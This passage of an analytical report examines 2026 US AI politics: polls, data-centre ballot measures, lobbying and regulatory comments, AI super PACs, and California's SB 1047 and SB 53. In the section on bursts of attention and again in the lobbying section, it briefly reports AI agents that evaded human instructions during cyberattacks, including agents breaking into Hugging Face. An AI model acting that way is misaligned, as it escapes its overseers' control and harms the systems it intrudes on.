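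An issue can move votes between parties only if voters see a difference between them. In AP-NORC's poll, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 per cent trusted neither. If the 44 per cent who preferred one party were spread evenly across people with different priorities, they would make up 44 per cent of the 21 per cent who put AI in their top five, or only about 9 per cent of Americans.

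The exit poll in November seems to contradict this. NBC's version found that 23 per cent of voters called AI "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called it a "major" factor, 56 per cent in all. Two thirds expected AI to harm society more than help it, according to NDTV Profit. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate on AI policy, but that its shape is unclear.

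The 56 per cent figure cannot show support for a law against catastrophic risks, because the question joined AI to data centres. Accounts of the wording differ. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) gives it as "AI and data centers", while Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, mention only data centres. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) refers to "AI data centers" and also reports a figure of over half. This is probably the same result rather than independent confirmation, since Asianet Newsable's *Voters Send Sharp Warning As Economic Anxiety Shapes Outcomes* (2026) describes one exit poll that the research firm SSRS ran for a group of media organisations. Under any of these wordings, the figure would combine voters angry about their electricity bills with those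 who fear an engineered pandemic. It would also include voters who want a data centre in their town for the jobs, because the question asked how much the subject mattered, not which side they took.

Voters could also call as many issues "major" as they liked. Roughly nine in ten did so for the cost of living, and about as many for government corruption (CBS News, 2026). The stronger word "crucial" separates issues better. In a different survey, the AP Voter Poll, more than half of voters called corruption crucial, and slightly fewer said the same of the cost of living (Boston 25 News, *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections*, 2026). NBC's 23 per cent for AI and data centres is less than half the share for corruption, and happens to be close to Navigator's 21 per cent.

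In an August survey of 1,000 adults, 65 per cent opposed data centres in their communities, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), which was written by the researchers who ran the survey. Asked to explain why in their own words, 28 per cent of respondents mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent the cost of power and water. Another 13 per cent expressed a broad distrust of AI or its industry, which is about one complaint about AI for every four local ones. If the same proportions held among the 56 per cent, about 11 per cent of voters would have had AI itself in mind. This is a very rough estimate, because it applies answers from one survey to a different question in another.

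Data centres arguably stand for broader concerns than water and noise. They are among the few parts of the AI industry that people can see, and Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* calls them a "convenient proxy" for larger debates about the future. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that they represent voters' fear of losing their livelihoods to AI. CBS News found that people who expect AI to do more harm than good are more likely to oppose a local data centre. But even if data centres are a proxy, the concerns Steinhauser lists are jobs, energy prices and corruption, and a legislator who responded to those would write quite a different law from SB 53.

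### The votes on data centres

Ballot measures are better evidence than polls of what voters will act on, because they change rules. The Free Press Journal, using a count by Ballotpedia and CNBC, reports 41 local measures to restrict data centres in ten states, 21 of them in Ohio. The measures included bans, temporary halts, limits on energy use and requirements for a public vote before construction. Voters sided against the industry on all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota, where they rejected extra reviews of industrial projects. Other trackers give slightly different totals.

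None of the 41 measures concerned how a company tests or releases a frontier model, so voters had no chance to approve or reject such a rule. A town can refuse permission for a building, but it has no practical way to license a model that a company trains in another state. The measures also came from places where people had already organised against data centres, so they are weaker evidence about the rest of the country.

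It is harder to say whether data centres changed who won. CBS News reported that most Republicans opposed a data centre in their area but still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. Even strong opposition evidently had little effect on how they voted. In Talking Points Memo, the survey researchers found that opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after allowing for party, ideology and demographics. They suggest that the issue helped the Democrats. It may have, but voters also adopt the positions of candidates they already like, and one can't tell from a single survey which came first.

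### Whether talk of extinction hides present harms

Some critics fear that warnings about human extinction distract people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and fake pornography. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 9,300 people in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. They randomly assigned participants to read five headlines and short summaries about AI's threat to humanity, its present harms, or its benefits. A control group read none. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that what the groups read would differ in topic but not tone.

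The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause such disasters by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they did not consistently lower concern about present harms. In the second experiment, readers of these headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference just short of statistical significance after correction for the many outcomes tested. There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment, where participants thought present harms more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read.

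This is fairly good evidence against distraction in individuals, at least in the short term. It does not settle the matter for governments, because, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the experiments leave open how institutions set their agendas, spend their money and direct regulators' attention. A committee with time for only one AI bill this year has to choose between two concerns, even if voters can easily worry about both.

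### Bursts of attention and visible harms

Public-choice theory suggested that attention to AI would come in bursts and favour visible harms. Navigator's figures clearly show the bursts. The share of people who put AI among their top five issues rose by 4 points in the eight months to August 2026, then by 10 points in two months. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution links the more intense debate to companies' disclosures of cyberattacks by AI agents that seemed to evade human instructions. Election campaigns were also criticising data centres in those months, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the rise.

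The evidence on visible harms is mixed. When voters could change a rule directly, they restricted buildings they could see. But about eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government, about as many as said the same of protecting workers. When Navigator Research asked for people's top two concerns about AI, 44 per cent chose safety and security, compared with 35 per cent each for the economy and for society. That safety option covered scams as well as dangerous weapons and threats to humanity, so it has the same fault as the exit poll's question.

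The agents' attacks also make the distinction between visible and invisible harms less clear, because they gave voters a real example of models escaping control before any catastrophe. If incidents like these keep the public interested, laws on catastrophic risk may lag less far behind laws on fake images than in the forecast. Navigator could test this by repeating its question in a quiet month of 2027. If only 10 per cent of respondents then put AI among their top five issues, legislators who had waited for public pressure would have missed most of it.

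## Records of lobbying, public comments and campaign money

American law requires companies and campaign groups to report what they spend on federal lobbying and elections, and most federal agencies publish the comments they receive on proposed rules. These records are good evidence of who tried to influence AI policy, but much weaker evidence of whether anyone succeeded.

### Comments to federal agencies

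A federal agency writing detailed rules first publishes a proposal, or a request for information if it has not yet decided what to propose. Anyone may send a written comment, and the agency must consider the comments before it issues a final rule. In 2010 the legal scholar Wendy Wagner described how this process can lead to "information capture", in which firms submit so much technical material that they gain an advantage over everyone else. AI developers seem well placed to do this, since they know far more about their models than officials do.

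Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of it in 2,664 comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. They used a language model to identify citations, and it found 81 to 90 per cent of those they had marked by hand in a test set. Longer comments tend to cite more, so they estimated how much each kind of commenter would cite if all comments were the same length.

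| Commenter | Citations in a comment of typical length | Research articles cited, compared with businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 2.5 | 0.6 times |
| Businesses | 4.0 | – |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 6.7 | No reliable difference |
| Government bodies | 8.6 | 5.6 times |
| Civil society groups | 9.3 | 3.4 times |
| Universities | 9.6 | About 8 times |

Universities supplied 2.4 times as many citations as businesses did, and civil society groups 2.3 times as many. Businesses mostly cited websites, about six for every research article.

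This is evidence against the idea that companies win by overwhelming officials with research. Wagner was worried about the total amount of material, and the totals are also evidence against it. Although businesses sent more of these comments than any other group, businesses and trade associations together cited about 1,190 research works, compared with about 2,450 for civil society groups and universities.

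Citations are an imperfect measure of technical material. An engineer at an AI company can write ten pages about how a model behaves without citing anything, and an official may find those pages the hardest to check. Tran and colleagues point out that their website category can include technical reports. AI developers publish much of their research on their own websites, so the real gap in research citations is probably smaller than the table shows. Trade associations cited legal sources at 3.3 times the rate of businesses, and government documents at 2.3 times the rate, which suggests that some firms leave the legal argument to the associations that represent them.

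Preprints, papers that researchers post online before other experts review them, made up 41.9 per cent of the cited research. The share did not differ reliably between kinds of commenter. Of the 921 different preprints, 43.5 per cent had since passed peer review. Preprints can be good research, and officials who waited for peer review would often be reading about obsolete models. But the experiments on officials suggest they pay too little attention to how precise a result is, so they may not discount early findings as much as they should.

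More than half of the commenters cited their own organisation's work at least once, but 38 of them, or 5 per cent, made 55 per cent of all such citations. Those 38 included civil society organisations, universities and trade associations as well as businesses, so companies are not the only organisations that may be steering regulators towards their own evidence.

Tran and colleagues interpret these patterns in Pielke's terms, describing civil society groups as honest brokers, because these groups cite many kinds of source, and businesses as issue advocates. The data are not enough to support these labels, because the study did not record which options a comment endorsed. A campaign group can cite thirty papers in support of a single option, such as a ban.

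The study also could not measure influence, because many of the proposals and requests have not led to a regulation. Tran and colleagues review research on other subjects, which has had mixed results. Susan Webb Yackee and her co-authors found that businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules. Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that agencies did not change the binding text in about two thirds of the cases where they cited a comment. Love thinks agencies acknowledge comments partly to defend their rules in court. The number of citations a company or university receives may therefore not reflect its influence on the final rule.

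The two parties tend to draw on different research. *Partisan Disparities in the Use of Science in Policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang, 2025) examines the research that congressional committees and think tanks cite. As Tran and colleagues summarise it, only 5 per cent of the cited papers had citations from both parties' sides. This figure exaggerates the division somewhat, because a paper that only one document cites can't appear on both sides. Still, an expert whose paper appears in one party's reports can't assume that the other party has seen it. This is a problem for frontier AI because a federal safety law would probably need votes from both parties.

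### Lobbying

Federal lobbying by AI developers has grown quickly from a low base. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 and $1.56 million a year later, while OpenAI's spending rose from $560,000 to $1.02 million. According to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

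In the latest disclosures, which cover July to September 2026, the chip maker Nvidia reported spending $2.15 million on lobbying, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, each a record for the company, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). The headline's $7.5 million comes from the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, but the three filings total $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the difference to accounting methods, since Nvidia used the tax code's definition of lobbying and the other two used the lobbying law's. The lower total is safer to use because anyone can check it against the filings.

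Older technology companies still spend more. Apple reported $3.1 million for the same quarter and Google regularly exceeds $3 million, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US*. Fortune counted 307 lobbyists working for Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI in early 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress. Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* reports that the share of federal lobbyists who worked on AI rose from 11 per cent in 2020 to 26 per cent in 2025, though many of them also worked on other subjects.

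Figures for safety groups are less complete. Americans for Responsible Innovation lobbies on AI regulation but did not name particular bills in its latest engagement, according to Legis1. Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund* puts the fund's federal lobbying spending in 2025 at about $420,000, but the site could not verify the number. Safety groups also lobby in the states. Encode AI and the Secure AI Project hired lobbyists in Nebraska within days of each other, according to the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left*. The Secure AI Project does not disclose its donors.

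A lobbying filing lists how much a company spent, which subjects it raised and which offices it contacted. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that these details don't show whether the company supported a provision or got its way. Anthropic and Nvidia both lobbied on export controls, for example, but Anthropic has publicly argued for strict limits on selling advanced chips to China, while Nvidia wants to sell them. Adding their spending together as "industry pressure" would treat some money spent on opposing sides as if it served the same goal.

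Cause and effect are also difficult to separate. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, early in the record quarter, which gave legislators more reason to act. Companies lobby hardest when they expect new rules, so heavy lobbying may accompany strict laws even if every lobbyist weakens them a little. And if Hall and Deardorff are right, much of the money pays for help to legislators who already agreed with the company. The growth in spending fits Callander's prediction that the industry will gain political resources while governments wait, but lobbying totals can't test his prediction that laws will be weaker as well.

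Much influence never appears in these filings. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), by Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and two co-authors, draws on interviews with 17 AI policy experts about how companies might capture American AI regulation. Agenda-setting, or steering officials towards some problems and away from others, came up in 15 interviews, and advocacy such as lobbying came up in 13. Ten experts mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned control of the information that officials receive. Most of the experts worried that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that emphasised some goals at the expense of others.

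These interviews predate both SB 53 and the industry's large election funds, so they are now mainly a record of what informed people feared in 2024. They also record opinions about influence, and an expert may know that a company paid for a research centre without knowing whether this changed any legislator's mind. But the interviews explain why a company could have a great deal of influence while reporting only $2 million a quarter on lobbying.

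### California's training-data law

The most convincing evidence of a lobbyist's influence would be an objection that later became an amendment. AB 2013, a 2024 California law, shows how hard it is to infer such influence from a law's final text. It requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data, including its sources and whether it contains copyrighted works or personal information.

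Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that such summaries can't achieve much of what people want from them. An author who suspects that a company trained on her novel needs a yes or no answer, but a summary might tell her only that the data included copyrighted books. The summary would also be very hard for an outsider to check. A model can memorise a passage without ever reproducing it, so testing the finished model and finding nothing doesn't show that the passage was absent from the training data. Shen and colleagues call the first problem a specification gap and the second an enforcement gap. They also describe an impact gap, in which companies may publish everything the law requires without changing how they behave.

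AB 2013 requires companies to publish a summary of their data, which those worried about copyright lawsuits would much rather do than open the data to inspection. That fit with the industry's wishes suggests lobbying, but Carpenter and Moss require more evidence than that to conclude that lobbyists shaped a law. Shen and colleagues trace the requirement partly to academics who had campaigned for data disclosures modelled on food nutrition labels, which are also summaries that the manufacturer writes. The legislators may have followed expert advice quite faithfully on this point, and the advice itself may have been weak.

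To show that lobbyists weakened the law, a researcher would have to compare the bill's successive drafts with the dated objections of companies and trade associations. If a demanding clause disappeared soon after they objected to it, and the bill's supporters had not asked for the change, that would be good evidence. Even then, the legislators might have found the objection persuasive on its merits.

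### Campaign money and misleading win rates

Much of the election money came from super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Two networks of super PACs opposed each other over AI in the 2026 congressional elections. Public First wants stricter regulation, while Leading the Future wants light federal rules that override state laws. Each network has one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans.

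| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Donors from the AI industry | Anthropic; its head, Dario Amodei | OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman; the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz |
| Spending | More than $63 million, by its own count | At least $54 million |
| Candidates for Congress it backed | 17 | 48 |
| Elected | 10 (59%) | 41 (85%) |

The spending and results come from NDTV Profit, which published them when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided. Other totals are lower. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a tracker's count of $79 million in AI super PAC spending across 68 House and Senate seats. Public First's own count may include work missing from federal election filings, so the two networks' totals are not strictly comparable.

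Leading the Future gave to plenty of candidates in safe seats who would almost certainly have won anyway, which helps explain why it appears to have done much better with less money. In an invented example, a group that backs 40 candidates with a 97 per cent chance of winning and eight with a 30 per cent chance can expect about 41 of the 48 to win even if its money has no effect.

Public First's ten wins in 17 races are weak evidence too. If every race had been a coin toss, it would have had about a three in ten chance of backing ten or more winners. A fair test would compare each result with an independent forecast made before the money arrived. In *Election results*, White partly does this by separating races that forecasters rated as competitive from those with a clear favourite.

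Researchers would have few competitive races to study. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated just before the election that only 5 per cent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. In the most prominent of these, two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican senator for South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Her defeat may not mean that AI money had become a liability, since Republicans without any AI money also lost. The Straits Times' *US midterms* notes that the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and that voters were angry about the cost of living and a war in Iran.

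Other industries' records give little support to the idea that money decides close races. The cryptocurrency industry spent $166 million on these elections, including $64 million to defeat Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat who won. Its super PAC, Fairshake, became the model for Leading the Future after the 2024 elections. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* argued in 2025 that the evidence for Fairshake swinging elections was weak and that its influence came mostly from marketing. Such a reputation can still affect policy, because legislators who believe an industry can end their careers may avoid a fight with it.

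Spending on safe seats can also be sensible. A member who is certain to be in Congress next year is worth knowing, and a group that wants less regulation often needs only to block a bill. Leading the Future's spokesman said after the election that AI regulation can't pass without 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can block it. In a safe seat, the primary effectively chooses the member. The network put $27.38 million into primaries, where it thought it could do more to make candidates known and shape their approach to AI, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

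Leading the Future did not always gain allies by funding candidates. It spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he came out in favour of state AI rules that its donors opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's largest beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. Other winners share the network's views, but it chooses candidates partly for their views, so their wins don't show that its money persuaded anyone. Voters may not have been thinking about AI. Gold (2025) reported in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* that one of the network's first two ads, for a Texas Republican, did not mention AI directly.

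### AI money on both sides

Some of the money in the 2026 elections supports AI regulation, although Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Infobae that all of it is on the side of no regulation. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Public First Action had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Public First Action is a nonprofit with ties to three super PACs, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Sledge adds that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's millions on elections. The restriction may matter less than it seems, because a network that can fund its other work with one donor's money can spend more of its remaining money on candidates.

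Meta set up a separate super PAC, partly to fight state regulation. The industry is therefore not the kind of interest group Stigler described, whose members agree on what they want from the state. Callander would probably welcome the split, since he wants AI companies to check one another's political power.

David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Space Daily. On this view, Anthropic is the bootlegger and the safety campaigners it funds are the Baptists. SB 53 doesn't fit this accusation or the R Street Institute's similar argument well, because its main duties fall on large developers such as Anthropic. Anthropic may still gain if customers trust a regulated product more, but campaign records can't show its motive. Both networks also want the AI industry to flourish,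 and voters who want AI development to stop had no network of comparable size on their side.

### Alex Bores and Scott Wiener

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator and an author of the state's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act. He ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in New York City. Leading the Future made him its first target in November 2025, when he was far from leading a crowded field (Weigel 2025, *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*). An early ad claimed that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules". Another said that groups funded by the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried were backing him, a claim that Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* found to be inaccurate.

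Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He finished second in the June 2026 primary even though his side spent almost twice as much. We can't tell how he would have done without the ads. He may have lost because the attacks worked, or he may have come as close as he did because they made him famous. On the eve of the vote, Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) judged that the many ads, mailers and texts had mainly raised his profile.

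The result was also a poor test of voters' views on regulation. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated an author of the law it disliked but did not get an opponent of such laws into Congress.

Leading the Future may have hoped to frighten other legislators. A state legislator thinking of sponsoring a similar bill now knows that it could bring $8 million of hostile ads if she ever runs for Congress, but also that a rival network may spend even more to defend her. Election results can't show which consideration weighs more, because a bill that nobody dares to introduce leaves no record. The campaign did cause trouble for its funders. After the primary, OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future. Both networks then mostly stayed out of general elections, according to Miller,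 Dahlkamp and Wendler in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*.

Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won his race for the House in November. Public First had transferred $3 million to a committee that supported him. Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, also won a House seat with the network's help. No one can say whether either of them needed the money. Their influence could extend beyond their two votes in a chamber of 435. Wiener has spent years drafting frontier AI bills and negotiating their wording, so he can offer colleagues the kind of help that Hall and Deardorff describe lobbyists giving.

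## California: from a vetoed bill to an expert report to a law

Before he ran for Congress, Scott Wiener twice persuaded California's legislature to pass a bill regulating frontier AI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in September 2024, asked a panel of academics for advice, and signed the second, SB 53, a year later. The case is unusually well documented because the panel published its advice and the Assembly's privacy committee wrote analyses in July and September 2025 of what SB 53 required, what its opponents wanted and what legislators then cut.

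### The bill that Newsom vetoed

SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. The September analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), summarises SB 1047's requirements. Before training, a developer had to write a safety protocol, secure the model against theft and be able to shut it down completely. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable critical harm, and it could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk. It also had to hire an outside auditor. A new Board of Frontier Models would set auditing standards and update the definition of a covered model. Companies that rent out computing power would have to find out whether a customer meant to train a covered model.

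Developers would also have sent their safety plans to the Attorney General, who could have held developers liable if a model they directly controlled caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). This went well beyond disclosure, because the state could have found a developer's precautions inadequate even if the developer had described them honestly and followed them.

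Wiener had already softened the bill to get it that far. In August 2024 he dropped the Frontier Model Division, the agency whose growth Dean Ball feared, and gave some of its work to the board. He also removed criminal penalties for false statements and narrowed the Attorney General's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic had asked for several of these changes.

Google, Meta and OpenAI still opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk, who owns the developer xAI, gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). The bill would have put the same duties on all of them, so compliance costs alone can't explain the sides they took. Among scientists, Bengio and Hinton supported the bill, while LeCun and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li opposed it.

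### The governor's reasons

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) rejected two common arguments against legislating, that there was no problem to solve and that California should leave the subject to Congress. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

He objected to the bill's design. It covered only the largest and most expensive models, which he thought could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous. It would also have applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not the system was used in a risky setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing.

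Senator Wiener's office replied that the veto message faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. That is a fair description, but the two criticisms are compatible, since a law could cover dangerous small models and leave harmless uses of large ones alone. Heim and Koessler's recommendation to use a compute threshold only as a first filter partly answers the first criticism. A law that misses some dangerous models can also make others safer.

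Neither design objection seems to have been decisive, because Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same features. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, adds a revenue test that exempts more developers from its main duties, and does not take into account where a model is used. But its duties and penalties were much lighter, and by then he had a report from his own panel to cite. In his veto message, Newsom also boasted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. A public-choice theorist would suspect that the companies' presence mattered more than the bill's design, but the message isn't enough evidence to tell.

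### Three academics and a long report

Three people led Newsom's panel, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models: Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI; Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047, the bill Newsom had just vetoed, but the group still recommended outside checks on developers, which the bill had also included. Choosing the experts gave Newsom some control over their advice, but his choice of Li did not produce a report tailored to the industry.

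The group took public comments on a draft in March 2025 and published its final report on 17 June. The report drew on empirical research, simulations and the histories of other industries. Tobacco companies had concealed what they knew about lung cancer, and energy companies' internal documents had described harms that might be irreversible. The group concluded that independent assessments could have given governments better evidence earlier. These are persuasive examples of companies knowing more than the public, but they are viewed in hindsight, and cases where alarming internal documents proved wrong are less likely to be remembered.

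The group also quoted the developers themselves. OpenAI had written in April 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Google had reported that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model passed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks. The committee's July analysis, also called the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), quotes the group's recommendations at length:

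- Policymakers should concentrate on marginal risk, meaning danger beyond what search engines and other existing technology already pose.
- Developers should disclose the risks they find, their precautions and the reasoning that connects the two.
- Outsiders should assess the models too, because developers alone can't fully understand the risks and have a commercial interest in the answer.
- Developers should have to report adverse events, and users should be able to.
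- Whistleblower protection might cover good-faith warnings about dangers that break no law.
- No single threshold is adequate, and governments need a way to replace the measure itself as well as the number.

The report endorsed no particular bill, and both sides then quoted it accurately. The Secure AI Project, one of SB 53's sponsors, matched the bill to four of the report's recommendations. The California Chamber of Commerce and allied technology associations quoted its passages on marginal risk, the weakness of size thresholds, and the danger of publishing security details. An honest broker, in Pielke's sense, leaves the choice to others, so legislators were free to decide which recommendations counted.

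### Four versions of seven measures

When the Senate unanimously passed SB 53 in May 2025, the bill was much smaller and dealt mainly with whistleblowers and CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster for researchers. The vote is therefore weak evidence of support for frontier safety rules. Wiener added those rules in July, the Assembly committee strengthened them on 16 July, and legislators scaled them back in early September.

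| Measure | SB 1047 | Working group's report | SB 53 in July 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits | Outside auditor checks compliance | Third-party risk assessment is "essential" | Yearly independent audit from 2030 | None; developers describe how they use outside evaluators |
| Incident reports | To the Attorney General within 72 hours | Compulsory for developers, voluntary for users | To the Attorney General within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in danger | Same deadlines, but to the Office of Emergency Services, and for fewer kinds of incident |
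| Whistleblowers | Employees can report violations to the state | Consider protecting good-faith warnings even if no law is broken | Employees, contractors, unpaid advisers and board members | Only employees whose work concerns safety incidents |
| Thresholds | 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | Compute as a first filter at most; caution about tests of company size | 10^26 operations and $100 million in revenue | 10^26 operations for basic duties, plus $500 million in revenue for the main ones |
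| Rulemaking power | State regulations update who is covered | Some way to update both numbers and measures | Attorney General may redefine who is covered | Department of Technology advises, legislature decides |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's compute cost, 30% for repeat offences | No amount | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| Internal use | No use of a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Oversight should include internal testing | Developers publish their risk assessments | Developers send the state confidential summaries |

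Legislators had already left SB 1047's power to stop a dangerous model out of SB 53 before the September cuts, and the report had not recommended restoring it. For example, SB 53 never required developers to be able to shut a model down, and the July version only called for them to disclose whether they could.

The audit clause lasted about seven weeks. The Assembly committee added it because the working group had called third-party assessment essential, and set the start date at 2030 to give an immature auditing industry time to grow. But the clause only loosely followed the group's advice. The group favored outside testing because thousands of people with different backgrounds might find dangers that a company's own staff miss. SB 53's auditors would have checked only whether a developer had followed its own plan and whether the plan was clear enough to follow, so a developer with a poor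 plan could have passed. The developer would have kept the full audit, and the Attorney General would have received only a high-level summary. An auditor who broke the rules would have faced a fine of at most $10,000.

The revenue test is the clearest departure from the report. In July the committee added a second condition, $100 million in annual revenue, citing the group's view that compute is an imperfect measure. It took the figure from a proposal that Anthropic had published that month. But in its report the group had objected even more to tests based on company size, because small companies such as China's DeepSeek can build influential and possibly dangerous models.

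Legislators raised the revenue limit to $500 million in early September, but the signed law also places some duties on developers below it. Under the July text, those developers had no duties, however large their models. The signed law requires every developer above 10^26 operations to publish basic facts about a new model, report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It is weak on enforcement because the penalty clause, as reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California Statutes* (2026), fines only large frontier developers. A company with less than $500 million in revenue therefore faces no fine under the act for breaching its duties.

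By the time it was signed, the bill also no longer covered a large developer's smaller models. The July version would have required a company that met the thresholds to address all its general-purpose models in its safety plan, or explain why some posed no serious risk. The signed law applies only to models that exceed 10^26 operations. A large company could therefore train a smaller model with unusual skill in biology and leave it out of its safety plan. Newsom had criticized SB 1047 for overlooking such models.

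### What no longer counts as an incident

The signed law kept the deadlines for reporting incidents, but its narrower definition of an incident lost much of its value as an early warning. The July version of the bill would have required a developer to tell the state if anyone gained unauthorised access to a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. AGORA's text of the signed law requires a report only if this results in death or bodily injury, so a developer would have no duty under this clause to report a stolen frontier model until the thief, or whoever bought the model, had hurt somebody.

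The July version also required developers to tell the Attorney General when a model first crossed one of their own danger thresholds. A company that had written "on the cusp" in April would have had to report when its model crossed the threshold. The final law dropped this requirement. Large developers still have to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model, but they can keep it in-house for months before then.

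These cuts conflict with the group's reason for wanting the system. The group had pointed to other industries in which governments learn from equipment failures and near misses as well as injuries. Officials will learn less, and later, if most reports are required only after someone is hurt or killed.

The change to the rules on internal use is easier to defend. Developers often run their most advanced models privately before release. The July bill would have made them publish their assessments of the risks from this use, while the law requires them to send summaries to the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The public loses information, but the group had advised care in disclosing specific vulnerabilities. The reporting requirement may be the most useful new duty in the law, because it still informs the state about models that nobody outside the company has seen.

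### The penalties

The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, that is a drop from 2 per cent of a year's revenue to 0.2 per cent. For a company with $50 billion, which takes in $1 million about every ten minutes, it is a drop from 0.02 per cent to 0.002 per cent.

The comparison exaggerates the cut, because the July bill reserved the $10 million maximum for repeat offenders in the worst category. "Danger" in this table means a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe.

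| Violation | Maximum in July | Maximum as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Unknowing, no danger | $10,000, or nothing if a first violation was fixed within 30 days | $1 million |
| Knowing without danger, or unknowing with danger | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Knowing, with danger, first time | $1 million | $1 million |
| Knowing, with danger, repeated | $10 million | $1 million |

Legislators therefore raised the maximum penalty for minor violations and lowered it only for the most serious kind. The signed law ties the amount to the severity of the violation, so a late form should not bring a $1 million penalty. But the business groups had complained about this possibility and asked for 60 days to correct mistakes. Legislators did not grant this, and they also removed the 30 days allowed in the July text.

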